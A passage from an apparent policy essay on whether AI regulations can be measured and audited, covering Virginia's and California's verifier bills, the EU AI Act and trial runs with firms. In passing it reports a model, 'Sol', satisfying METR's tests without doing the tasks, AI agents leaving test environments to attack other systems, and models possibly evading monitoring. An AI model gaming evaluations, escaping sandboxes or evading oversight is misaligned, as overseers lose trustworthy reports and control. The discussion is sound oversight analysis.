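Whether a requirement can be measured also depends on the evaluator's access. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR thought this was enough to form a view on capability. It could not check whether training was teaching models to evade the company's monitoring, which it said would require deep access to internal systems. The evaluation was also done under a confidentiality agreement. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

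### What experts can check now

*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar test to two documents that governments use when they buy AI, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's "AI Procurement in a Box". Both had gone through long consultation and review, so any gaps were unlikely to come from careless drafting. The paper groups the technical requirements by subject, such as data, monitoring, explanation and privacy. Within each subject, it separates what experts can check now from what needs new technical work and what needs help from other disciplines.

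A single clause can contain all three. The Canadian directive requires tests for "unintended data biases and other factors that may unfairly impact the outcomes". An expert can already measure whether a group is underrepresented in the data, if group membership was recorded. Predicting how much the imbalance will affect the finished system's decisions is harder. Shen and colleagues give the example of traffic images whose human labellers disagreed to a known degree. Nobody can yet use that figure to predict how safely a car trained on the images will drive.

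Deciding what counts as unfair is a matter for lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. Shen and colleagues describe healthcare algorithms that predicted patients' costs without bias, but whose users treated cost as a measure of how ill someone was. Minority patients had less access to care, so less was spent on treating them, and the algorithms could make them look healthier than they were. Checking only the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have revealed this problem.

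Once someone has chosen what to measure in a system that is already in use, engineers can easily set an alarm for unusual values. Choosing the measures is harder, and adding more of them makes false alarms more likely. If a deployer watches twenty independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one that week is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Staff who receive false alarms most weeks will probably start to ignore alarms, so a duty to monitor "all relevant risks" could make monitoring worse.

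Existing methods also work better on tabular data than on images or text, and better when the checker can see the training data. Many firms that build on a frontier model have only the finished model, and Shen and colleagues leave open whether an expert with that access alone can check the data behind it. Shen and colleagues also assume throughout that enough qualified experts would be available. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research for AI governance, identifies a lack of talent, as well as a lack of tools, as a limit on regulators.

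Some systems fail at the first of the four questions because there is nothing to observe. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) uses "Impossible AI" for systems that supposedly do a task no system could do. For instance, criminality is not a valid human trait, so software cannot detect it in a face. Sexual orientation is real, but Sharma argues that nobody can map it onto facial features.

Ordinary safeguards can do harm here. An auditor might pass an emotion detector because its error rate is the same for men and women, although it detects emotion in neither. The first draft of the EU's AI Act took roughly this approach to emotion recognition, with duties to notify users and protect their data. After campaigners objected that the technology lacked a scientific basis, the final Act banned it in workplaces and schools, with exceptions. A ban is also easier to check, because the inspector only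 has to find out what the system is for. The difficulty is deciding what to ban. Sharma takes the examples from existing literature without trying to prove each one impossible, and the US standards institute NIST has defended some emotion recognition as "emerging experimental" work.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

If a requirement is hard to measure, choosing a lighter form of regulation might not solve the problem. Guha and colleagues examined four forms of regulation and found technical obstacles in all of them. They also considered institutional feasibility, meaning whether the executive branch has the capacity to develop and implement the rules.

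Disclosure rules, which require a company to publish information, are the easiest to start because the company does the collecting and officials can demand whatever is "material". But a company cannot disclose what it cannot find out. It may only be able to guess at a project's future impacts, and there is no consensus on what makes a good explanation of why a model gave a certain answer.

Checking the disclosures takes expertise that the agency may have hoped not to need. A team of about thirty Stanford students took more than a year to compile an inventory of US federal agencies' AI uses. A 2020 executive order then told the agencies to publish their own inventories. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI.

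Registering a model means filing information about it with the government. Officials need a criterion for deciding which models to register, but capability is hard to define objectively. The obvious substitute is a model's size or the computing power used to train it, since both are much easier to measure. But better algorithms let smaller models do what only large ones could do before, so these measures gradually become worse indicators of capability. Companies can also design products to avoid a threshold, as Nvidia did when it made slower chips to stay below an American export-control limit.

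A register also needs enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials, whose sponsors must report results to a federal database. Almost 55% of the sampled trials were in violation. Officials could impose penalties of thousands of dollars a day but had been reluctant to do so.

Licensing, under which a company needs permission before it acts, has the most demanding technical requirements. The agency must set its criteria in advance, often without knowing how people will use the model. A car safety agency can base its crash tests on common accidents because it knows what cars are for, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Developers also update their models often, and each update may change the behaviour that the agency approved. Requiring a new licence for every update would slow repairs, but if no update needs one, the model in use may soon differ from the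 one that was licensed.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on the article, estimates that setting up the agency and its criteria would take months, if not years. The federal government has since moved away from the idea. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order on voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators explicitly states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

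Audits need uniform criteria, because otherwise two auditors can examine the same system and disagree. Guha and colleagues write that a broad criterion, such as "does not discriminate", will mean different things to different auditors, while a narrow one may miss the harm or even make it worse, because some statistical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. New York City faced this dilemma when it required bias audits of hiring software. It delayed enforcement twice amid requests for clarification, before a final rule specified which ratios to calculate. Guha and colleagues also found no agency well placed to conduct AI audits itself, while reliance on outside auditors raises doubts about the auditors' independence.

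They conclude that Congress should be slow to regulate AI heavily. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that changing the form of a rule rarely removes a measurement problem. The categories also overlap. Illinois's SB 315, for example, combines disclosure, registration and auditing. A threshold in a developer's framework that nobody can measure will weaken both the disclosure and the audit.

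### Letting software do the checking

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that human checkers will be too slow however clear the rules are, because AI systems change so often that an assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. They propose two linked programs. An "Inspector" continuously compares the system with the law and sends the details of any breach to a "Mechanic", which repairs the system, for example by correcting a dataset or retraining a model. The Inspector then checks the system again.

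This is a design for future research, and Marino and Lane acknowledge its difficulties. The Inspector needs complete, current information about everything relevant to the law, including the system's intended use and its human oversight. Some of it will come from suppliers whom the operator has no reason to trust, and who may refuse to show the underlying data. Verifying a claim without seeing the data behind it, known as remote attestation, remains an "open problem". Until researchers solve it, the Inspector could certify a system based on a supplier's false statement.

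Automation would mostly help with duties that already have a clear pass mark. Software can check every hour whether logs exist, but someone has to decide what "reasonably free from errors" means for a dataset before software can check for it. The Mechanic may also find changes that satisfy the Inspector without making the system safer, much as Sol found ways to satisfy METR's tests without doing the tasks.

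### Leaving the standard open

Lawyers may find the four questions too strict. Negligence law has long required people to take "reasonable care" without specifying how much. Courts decide that case by case, and professions develop practices that later courts use as a guide. An open standard can also cover dangers that the drafters did not foresee, and it is harder to design around than a numerical limit. If every duty had to come with a measurement, legislatures could not regulate a new technology until methods for measuring compliance had been developed.

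This is a good argument for having courts apply open standards. A judge usually examines one event after the harm has happened, with experts on both sides. If the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses. An auditor, however, has to sign a conclusion every year, usually before any harm has occurred and with nobody arguing the other side.

Financial auditors do sign opinions on open questions, such as whether a company can stay in business. But they draw on a long record of practice, which took a long time to develop. Financial audits date from the mid-nineteenth century, but the United States standardised its financial accounting only after the crash of 1929. Even with this record, more definite rules seem to help. Guha and colleagues cite a Belgian study of such opinions, which found that a rules-based approach reduced errors and made auditors more independent.

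An auditor can probably apply "reasonable care" when the duty concerns conduct and there are enough comparable companies to show what careful conduct looks like. For example, the auditor can check whether a developer investigated a worrying test result before release and compare that with what other developers do. But there are only a few large frontier developers, so common practice may be whatever those same companies have chosen to do. An auditor can also apply "substantially complied", the standard in SB 315, if the framework is specific, by listing the departures from it and judging how serious they are. The auditor has no such list to work from when the standard is "poses no unreasonable risk".

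A drafter can keep the open standard and still give the auditor a question it can answer. The developer would have a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, which the Attorney General could enforce in court. The auditor would report only on whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the records support its stated results, and how uncertain those results are. The statute should also allow the auditor to report that the evidence supports no conclusion. No statute required METR to reach a verdict on Sol, so it could publish all three estimates and state that it considered none of them robust.

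## How legislatures examine a bill's feasibility before the vote

Asking auditors whether a duty is measurable is most useful while the bill can still be changed. Many governments have a formal procedure for checking bills before they are enacted, but most of these procedures estimate what a law would cost or whether a public agency could run it. AI laws also depend on private auditors, standards committees and the firms that use the models, so it matters whom each procedure consults.

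### Four official procedures

The European Commission writes an impact assessment before it proposes a major law. Its officials describe the problem, compare several options, estimate the costs and consult the public. Any auditor or deployer can respond to the consultation. For the AI Act, the Commission's 2020 consultation drew 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business associations.

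The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a review body inside the Commission, then gives an opinion on the draft assessment. If the opinion is negative, the draft normally goes back to the officials who wrote it. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum to the AI Act proposal, the Board gave a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and a positive one in March 2021, once officials had substantially revised the draft.

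The Board reviews the Commission's assessment and has no say over later amendments. Parliament and Council can assess the effects of their own changes, but they don't have to. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, so the Commission's original assessment did not cover the European rules that matter most to frontier developers.

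The Netherlands has a formal implementation test, in which those who must carry out a bill report before the vote whether they can. The ministry sends its draft to the responsible agency, such as the Tax Administration. The agency's staff work out how many people they would need, what they would have to change in their computer systems, whether they could enforce the rule and how soon they could start. Parliament receives the result with the bill. It can still pass the bill, but its members will know if the agency expects to be late.

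The Dutch test is a good way to find an understaffed regulator, but it covers public agencies, while companies have to use separate consultations. If the Dutch parliament considered a copy of Illinois's SB 315, the test would cover the officials who receive the audit reports but not the auditors who write them.

Germany's practice check starts from a concrete case. The economics ministry has used it on solar power to find out what stops people from installing panels. Officials go through the case step by step with companies, associations and authorities, including the people who carry out the law, and list the obstacles. The check cannot block a bill. It is easier to use on existing law, because participants can describe what has already happened to them. With a new AI duty, they would have to imagine the effects or try it out. The second option is similar to the trial runs with firms that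 the next section covers.

American legislatures mostly examine what a bill would cost. A fiscal note estimates the cost to the government and the number of staff positions required, usually from figures that the affected agency supplies. The Congressional Budget Office does similar work for federal bills and also estimates whether complying would cost private companies more than a set amount. California also prepares fiscal estimates for ballot measures. In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) wrote one for a proposed commission to regulate frontier AI companies.

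Fiscal notes have more influence than their narrow subject suggests, because they go to appropriations committees, which can stop or rewrite a bill. California's SB 813, a bill on verifying AI systems, had to pass such a committee and did so in January 2026 by five votes to two, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

| Procedure | Who answers | What comes out | Power over the bill | Role of private auditors and deployers |
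|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU impact assessment | Commission officials, after a public consultation | A comparison of options and their costs | A negative opinion can delay the proposal | They can respond to the consultation |
| Dutch implementation test | The agency that would run the law | A report on staff, systems, enforcement and timing | None, but parliament sees the result | None |
| German practice check | Companies, associations and authorities | A list of obstacles and possible remedies | None | They take part if the ministry invites them |
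| US fiscal note | Government agencies, through a budget office | An estimate of public costs and posts | An appropriations committee can stop or rewrite the bill | Usually none |

### Virginia: from a licensing scheme to a study

Virginia Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced HB 797 in January 2026 to create a market in independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a state credentials to assess AI models or systems. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have required IVOs to have a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA).

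An applicant would have submitted a plan naming the risks it intended to verify and proposing, for each one, a definition of an acceptable level, metrics, targets and a way to measure them. VITA could have granted the licence only if the applicant was independent of the AI industry and "every element" of its plan was adequate. The agency's staff would therefore have had to judge risk-measurement methods on which experts themselves disagree.

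A council of up to 12 qualified people would have advised VITA. The bill barred them from working for a developer or deployer of AI, and it defined a deployer as anyone who puts an AI system into operation in Virginia. Read literally, this definition covers a university that runs a chatbot for its students. The bill named research institutions as a possible source of council members, but the definition could have excluded most of their staff. Anyone who tried to list 12 candidates would have noticed the problem quickly.

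The official check was a fiscal note. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), dated 26 January, put the yearly cost at $860,000 to begin with:

- $300,000 for two new posts;
- $60,000 for the council, at $5,000 per member;
- $500,000 for 20 medium- and high-risk uses of AI, at about $25,000 each.

The projected total reaches $1,396,800 in fiscal year 2031, because the third item rises by 20% a year while the other two stay fixed. VITA also wanted $1 million to start the programme, because licence revenue would arrive a year late. It first had to write regulations, get them approved and build a licensing system.

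That delay is useful information about whether the bill could be carried out, and a legislature could easily overlook it. But the 20 uses seem to come from a registry of AI projects that VITA already kept, and they do not indicate how many organisations would apply for a licence or how long it would take to examine a plan. The note allows for two extra staff but does not address whether they could judge a test for, say, dangerous biological knowledge, or whether any qualified verifiers existed. On 6 February, the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget issued a revised note for the House's version of the bill, with the same figures.

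On 4 February, the Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee had already proposed replacing the companion bill with an order to study the idea (Virginia General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 384*, 2026). Another Senate committee later proposed the same for HB 797. The bills passed by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model. The governor approved HB 797 on 8 April, with effect from 1 July (FastDemocracy, 2026).

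The enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate the "feasibility and impact" of a framework for IVOs. The commission must consider six matters:

- the nature and size of the risks from AI deployed in Virginia;
- whether identifiable and measurable metrics are available to determine levels of risk;
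- existing standards for the measures that developers and deployers take to reduce risk;
- current methods and sources for evaluating whether those measures work;
- how other states assess whether AI models and applications follow industry standards;
- what it would cost to develop and run the framework.

If the commission recommends a framework, it must also evaluate whether a licensing scheme is feasible and whether VITA or another agency could manage it.

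These questions are much better than the fiscal note's. The items on metrics and methods come close to the test of measurability in the previous section, and a legislature that asked them first could avoid licensing people for work that can't be done. However, none of the six requires the commission to count qualified verifiers, find out whether they could stay independent of the companies they assess, or ask developers what access they would give. The commission may look into these things, but it could answer every question without speaking to any auditors or deployers.

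It also had little money and time. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, provides $25,000 for the work, the same amount VITA had estimated for handling one AI project. The report was due on 1 November 2026, four months after the act took effect.

Before the study was finished, Hayes told Virginia's public radio in October that "We've already made the decision", referring to AI regulation in the 2027 session (Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026)). He had sponsored the licensing bill and chairs the commission that was studying it. He expected chatbots, children's safety and online privacy to come up, so the question of IVOs may still be open. Even so, a study is less likely to stop a scheme when the study's chairman introduced it.

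Virginia's legislature may have replaced the proposed licensing scheme with a study partly because of cost, as an appropriations committee proposed the study for the companion bill. Federal pressure was probably another reason. President Trump had signed an order in December 2025 that threatened the broadband funding of states that regulated AI. Hayes thought $300 million was at stake and withdrew one of his bills, on ticket-buying bots, because of it (Radio IQ's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)). A study let the legislature keep considering the idea without regulating anyone. Given these other motives, the change is not evidence that Virginia found licensing unworkable.

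The one implementation gap Virginia found was in the legislature itself. Radio IQ reported that staff of the state's audit commission found "limited technology law expertise" in the office that drafts bills. The staff suggested that hiring outside lawyers might be cheaper than building up that expertise.

### California: four questions in 59 days

California passed a framework for certifying IVOs before studying their use. SB 813, which creates the framework, became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Nine days later, Governor Newsom asked whether the state could make much greater use of IVOs.

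His State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* told the Government Operations Agency to advise on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of at least four changes to the law:

- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- having the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments of frontier companies independently verified;
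- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO regularly checking that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more kinds of loss of control.

Newsom's order followed several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Some of its ideas, including outside audits and a kill switch, had already appeared in the vetoed SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 also required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. That version would have given auditors more than four years to prepare.

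Three of Newsom's four proposals rely on IVOs, but the same order gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for becoming one. The advice was due on 16 November 2026, when nobody could know which organisations would qualify. The agency could still have counted likely candidates and asked how many laboratories each could staff. But the order required it to consult only the state's emergency services office and "national experts", and did not mention auditors, developers or deployers.

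The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on the due date. It recommends that the state set mandatory standards and that licensed IVOs turn these into test procedures. The IVOs would assess models continuously, with sufficient access, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, citing the Anadolu news agency). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state could cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

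The report does address some conditions that verification depends on, including access and independence. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much an outside evaluator may be unable to check, and how a confidentiality agreement can limit what the evaluator publishes. A legal right to access and a direct line to the regulator would help with both problems. On independence, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they will keep working with them (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The report proposes that the state be able to revoke licences, and that it consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

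A feasibility check should collect evidence like Saurous's testimony, which came from an ordinary committee hearing. The report's four outside advisers were two professors, a former White House science official and a former technology executive. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had praised Connecticut's pilot programme for IVOs in a May press release by Fathom (2026). She knows the model well, but people who have to staff an audit would probably raise different objections from people who design the system.

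The recommendations, as CalMatters lists them, do not estimate how many qualified auditors exist, what continuous assessment would cost or when it could begin. A committee would need all three estimates before it could set an application date. The report also covers only catastrophic risk, not harms such as discrimination and job loss. Its coauthors argue that a system of auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to test for other harms later. That may be true of licensing and access rules, but someone who can test whether a model helps users make biological weapons cannot necessarily tell whether a hiring tool is fair.

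The shutdown proposal is the most detailed. If there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and large developers would have to show that they can shut their models down.

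Requiring developers to demonstrate a shutdown is sensible, and a willing developer could do so before the legislature votes. The demonstration would show how long a shutdown takes and which customers lose a service they depend on. It would not settle what happens to copies that other people have downloaded or stolen, which the developer cannot recall.

The cap on self-improvement needs a unit of measurement. Under the report's proposal, developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and an auditor could probably check that figure against internal records. But someone would first have to decide what counts. If an engineer lets a model write most of the code for a training experiment, the computing power involved might count in full, in part or not at all.

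The report would also shorten California's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. This would help most when the developer already knows what happened. In the invented accident at the Illinois water plant, most of the 15 days passed before the developer had reason to believe that its model was involved. Cutting the developer's reporting time from 72 hours to 48 would bring the incident report forward by one day.

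None of this is law yet. California's legislators could propose bills from 7 December 2026, so a committee could still ask auditors and developers the missing questions.

### What the Commission foresaw in 2021

The AI Act was proposed several years ago, so it allows a rough test of whether officials notice these problems in their assessments. The Commission foresaw that auditors would be scarce. In its memorandum, it explained that it let most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance partly because "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". It estimated that verification could cost a supplier €3,000 to €7,500.

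Self-assessment reduced but did not eliminate the demand for notified bodies, and a price of a few thousand euros is little help to a manufacturer if no notified body can take the work.

The Commission's proposed timetable was too optimistic. It would have applied the rules on notified bodies three months after the Act entered into force, which the final text extended to twelve. Most of the Act was to apply after two years, with much of the technical detail left to harmonised standards and common specifications as the fallback. The standards were late, and the EU moved the date for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027, forty months after the Act entered into force.

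Brookings' *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, written during the 2023 negotiations, argued that the Act's success would depend on enforcement and that every organisation involved would need AI expertise. It pointed to Germany, where federal ministries were struggling to hire technical staff for new data science labs and the leading graduate programme in data science for public policy took just 20 students a year. Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Spain seemed well prepared. Brookings acknowledged that these were signals rather than a systematic study.

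Brookings also doubted that notified bodies were worth the trouble. Ten of the draft's 85 articles dealt with them and the authorities that approve them, yet companies would rarely use them because self-assessment was faster and more certain. It suggested strengthening public authorities instead, with powers to examine trained models and make unannounced inspections.

Brookings was right to warn about capacity, but it treated the standards as merely "forthcoming" and wrote that independent review by notified bodies was "never strictly required". For biometric systems, that was true only if standards or common specifications arrived in time, so the late standards increased the need for the bodies whose usefulness Brookings questioned. An analyst who considers each institution separately can easily miss this connection. The backward mapping described earlier should reveal it, because the analyst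 starts with a provider trying to certify a product and works out what that provider needs next.

### How accurate advance estimates have been

One assessment cannot show how reliable the method is. Economists have compared larger numbers of forecasts with results, mostly for costs. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared regulators' predicted costs with later estimates of the actual costs for 28 regulations, many of them on the environment or workplace safety.

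The predicted total was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only three. Agencies did better on unit costs, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution. These estimates were often accurate, and when they were wrong they were too low about as often as too high. But for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, agencies consistently overestimated unit costs. The errors in the totals came largely from misjudging quantities, because agencies got the starting point wrong or fewer companies complied than expected.

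Virginia's fiscal note has the same weak point. Its estimate of $25,000 per AI project may be roughly right, but most of the yearly cost depends on the assumption that there will be 20 projects. With ten projects, the first-year cost would fall from $860,000 to $610,000, and with forty it would rise to $1.36 million.

Incomplete compliance also makes a low final cost harder to interpret. Suppose an agency expects 100 companies to spend $10,000 each on an audit, for a total of $1 million, but only 60 of them find an auditor, and they pay $11,000 each. The total is $660,000, well below the estimate, even though each audit cost more than expected and 40 companies never had one. A researcher who looked only at the total might conclude that the duty was easier to carry out than the agency had expected.

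Later reviews covered more rules but did not settle the matter. In 2005, the White House budget office concluded that agencies overestimate benefits more often than costs. Harrington (2006) examined a larger set of rules in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* and did not find this bias in benefit-cost comparisons.

Another reason these studies are weak evidence about AI statutes is that their samples tend to exclude the failures an implementation test is supposed to predict. A rule can enter the sample only if it took effect and somebody later measured what it cost. If a government postpones a duty because there are no auditors, there is no final cost to compare with the forecast, so the rule is not in the sample.

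Readiness dates would be easier to check. An agency or auditor could state before the vote when it expects to be ready and how confident it is, and the legislature could later compare the forecast with what happened. The AI Act's original dates were too early by 12 to 16 months, even if everyone meets the new ones.

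## Trial runs of draft rules with firms

Impact assessments, implementation tests and fiscal notes rely on predictions of how a rule will work. A legislature can also ask firms to follow the rule while it is still a draft, and watch what they do. Little evidence exists from such trials of AI rules, and much of it comes from a company that the rules would bind.

### From a draft clause to a second draft

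Policy prototyping means having firms apply a draft rule to real products, to see what they do and where they get stuck. It borrows from product design, where a company tries a rough version on users before it builds the final one. A committee would go through five steps:

1. Choose the provisions. A trial can cover only a few, so the committee picks those that depend on judgement or on information that somebody else holds.
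2. Recruit the firms. They should include small firms, firms without compliance staff and firms that build on other companies' models.
3. Have each firm carry out the duty for a product it really sells. If the clause demands a risk assessment, the firm writes one in the time the bill allows.
4. Record what each firm produces, how many hours it spends, whom it has to ask for information and which words bring it to a halt. Someone who would have to enforce the rule then examines the result.
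5. Redraft the clause and repeat the trial, preferably with new firms, because the old ones have learned what the drafters meant.

The third step distinguishes a trial from a consultation. A manager can read a duty to document training data and find it clear, then discover only when writing the document that nobody kept the records.

### Meta's Open Loop trials

Meta runs a policy prototyping programme called Open Loop. The company trains general-purpose models, so it has a direct interest in the AI Act. *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation*, which the company published when it was still called Facebook, describes much the same sequence of drafting, testing on real products, revising and making recommendations.

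Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)* describes an early trial in which ten European AI companies applied a prototype law requiring risk assessments, and a guide to carrying it out, to their own projects over four weeks in autumn 2020. The companies found risks that they might not otherwise have addressed. Open Loop concluded that such a law should define the types of risk it covers and come with detailed instructions. The trial suggests that willing companies can do a risk assessment in four weeks. The companies were satisfied with the exercise, but this does not show that their assessments were good.

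Andrade and Zarra (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, report on a larger trial that Meta ran with the Estonian government and Malta's Digital Innovation Authority. Sixty-two people from 53 companies discussed parts of the draft AI Act on a closed online forum for three weeks in June and July 2022. Forty-two of the companies were small or micro enterprises, and only four had more than 250 employees.

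| Part of the draft Act | What participants did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a provider or user | Chose their own role and assigned roles in invented cases | 45% disagreed that the two are always clearly distinct |
| Risk management | Rated their ability to foresee risks and misuse | Most were somewhat confident, but found customers' behaviour hard to predict |
| Data quality | Rated five requirements for feasibility | "Relevant" and "representative" seemed feasible; "free of errors" and "complete" did not |
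| Technical documentation | Rated their confidence in describing their systems | Only half knew how much detail the text wanted about development methods |
| Transparency and human oversight | Judged what skills users and overseers need | Overseers need more technical skill than ordinary users |

The most useful results concern duties that fall on the wrong party. The draft required providers to document how they had trained their systems, but a firm that builds on someone else's pre-trained model doesn't have that information. The final Act partly corrects this by requiring makers of general-purpose models to pass information to the companies that build on them.

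A trial can improve a clause but still leave it needing work, as the data requirements show. Parliament had already drafted a softer version, under which data had to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Participants preferred it because they could in principle comply, whereas the original duty was impossible to meet. But they could not tell what "best" meant, so compliance would have been hard to measure and the clause would have needed another trial.

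Most participants found the provisions clear and feasible. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because this time they answered questions about the text and did not have to produce the documents. The number of answers also fell, from 53 on data quality to 36 on the skills that overseers need. Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that companies facing regulation may give biased answers and misjudge their own ability to comply.

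Recruitment may have affected the results too. Most participants joined by personal invitation, and Meta offered advertising credits to selected companies that continued to the next phase. At least five of the firms sold AI governance products, so they probably knew more about regulation than a typical start-up and could expect to gain customers from it.

Meta's stake in the rules matters most when Open Loop turns its findings into advice. Andrade and Zarra tentatively conclude that the draft's high level of detail could make compliance harder, yet participants kept asking for more detailed guidance. The record of where participants got stuck is more trustworthy than that conclusion. In 2025, Open Loop brought together more than 120 experts in six European cities and called for "urgent and ambitious reform" of the EU's digital rules that would go beyond the Commission's own plans.

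Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an overview of the programme, states that the final Act incorporated many of the programme's key recommendations. This overlap does not show that the trial changed the law, because legislators were hearing similar complaints from elsewhere, and Parliament had changed the text on data quality before Open Loop asked anyone about it.

### Spain's sandbox for high-risk systems

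In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) quotes the AI Act's definition, which allows testing "in real-world conditions" where appropriate. Sandboxes usually test whether a product can comply with the law, rather than testing the law itself as policy prototyping does, but they can also show which requirements cause trouble.

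Spain's trial began too late to influence the Act's original text. Applications opened on 23 December 2024 (Ministry for Digital Transformation, *The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call*, 2024), almost five months after the Act entered into force. But the high-risk duties did not yet apply, so there was still time to find problems before companies had to comply.

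*Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, describes a trial run with twelve high-risk systems in biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, essential services, machinery and healthcare products. After training and advice, the companies went through simulated conformity assessments, which covered paperwork, such as risk records and the traceability of data, and technical performance, such as error rates and demographic bias. This was much closer to real compliance than the 2022 Open Loop forum.

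The sandbox produced 16 non-binding guides: two introductions, thirteen technical guides and a checklist. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) lists conformity assessment, logging, cybersecurity and incident reporting among their subjects. The guides are meant to help companies until harmonised standards arrive. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reports in *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) that Spain received 44 applications and that eleven systems completed the programme.

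That completion rate shows what selected firms can do with months of free expert help, which most companies will not have. Even free help takes up staff time, so firms that cannot spare anyone will tend not to apply. While the Act was still a draft, Sifted quoted the head of Shakers, a recruitment start-up that had applied to the sandbox, as saying that funding would let the company hire someone to handle the paperwork and deal with the government.

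A legislature would benefit most from a list of the requirements that systems failed in the simulated assessments, with the reasons. The official announcements give completion numbers and describe the guides but do not include failure rates. The guides may help a company cope with a badly written duty, but legislators may not learn from them that they should rewrite it. The closing event took place on 12 June 2026, seven weeks before the high-risk rules would have started under the original timetable. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) calls it an open question whether sandboxes can deliver both innovation and safety.

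### Tabletop exercises

Some duties apply only after a rare event, so a firm cannot try them out on a working product. A tabletop exercise replaces the event with a scenario. A facilitator reveals the scenario in stages, and at each stage participants say what they would do given what they know so far.

A committee could test an incident-reporting clause by putting representatives of a hospital, a software supplier, a frontier developer and the state agency in separate rooms and letting them communicate only by message. In the scenario, the hospital learns that an AI agent has changed a patient's prescription. The facilitator records when each party finds out, whom it tells and when it thinks the legal deadline starts. The committee can then repeat the exercise with different people and a clause that requires customers to notify the developer. If the report arrives sooner, the extra duty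 may be worth including.

Timings from the exercise will be too optimistic, because participants expect an incident, have cleared their diaries, and risk no lawsuit by admitting a mistake. A report that arrives on time in the exercise may therefore arrive late in practice. If it never arrives even under these conditions, the clause needs revising.

### The Commission's 2025 reality check

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposal describes a 2025 "reality check" at which companies and other stakeholders could tell the Commission directly about their experience of implementing the AI Act. The Commission also held other consultations, including a call for evidence that drew 513 responses and a panel that heard from 106 small and medium-sized firms.

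Together, these consultations revealed delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, and a lack of harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools. The Commission does not say which of these findings came from the reality check. It used the findings to justify amending the Act, including by delaying the high-risk rules.

Discussing the whole system can uncover gaps that no firm would find by testing its own product. But when the Commission published its proposal in November 2025, these gaps already existed and the main high-risk duties were due in nine months. The Commission confirmed a problem that somebody should have predicted before the Act passed.

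Who takes part also affects which remedy seems obvious. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights and human rights groups, criticises the Commission for relying heavily on reality-check discussions with industry, making no proper use of the Act's own advisory forum, and not producing a robust impact assessment. The Commission considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept for the delay, which it could have compared with faster guidance or more money for authorities. Waiting would harm the people whom high-risk systems assess.

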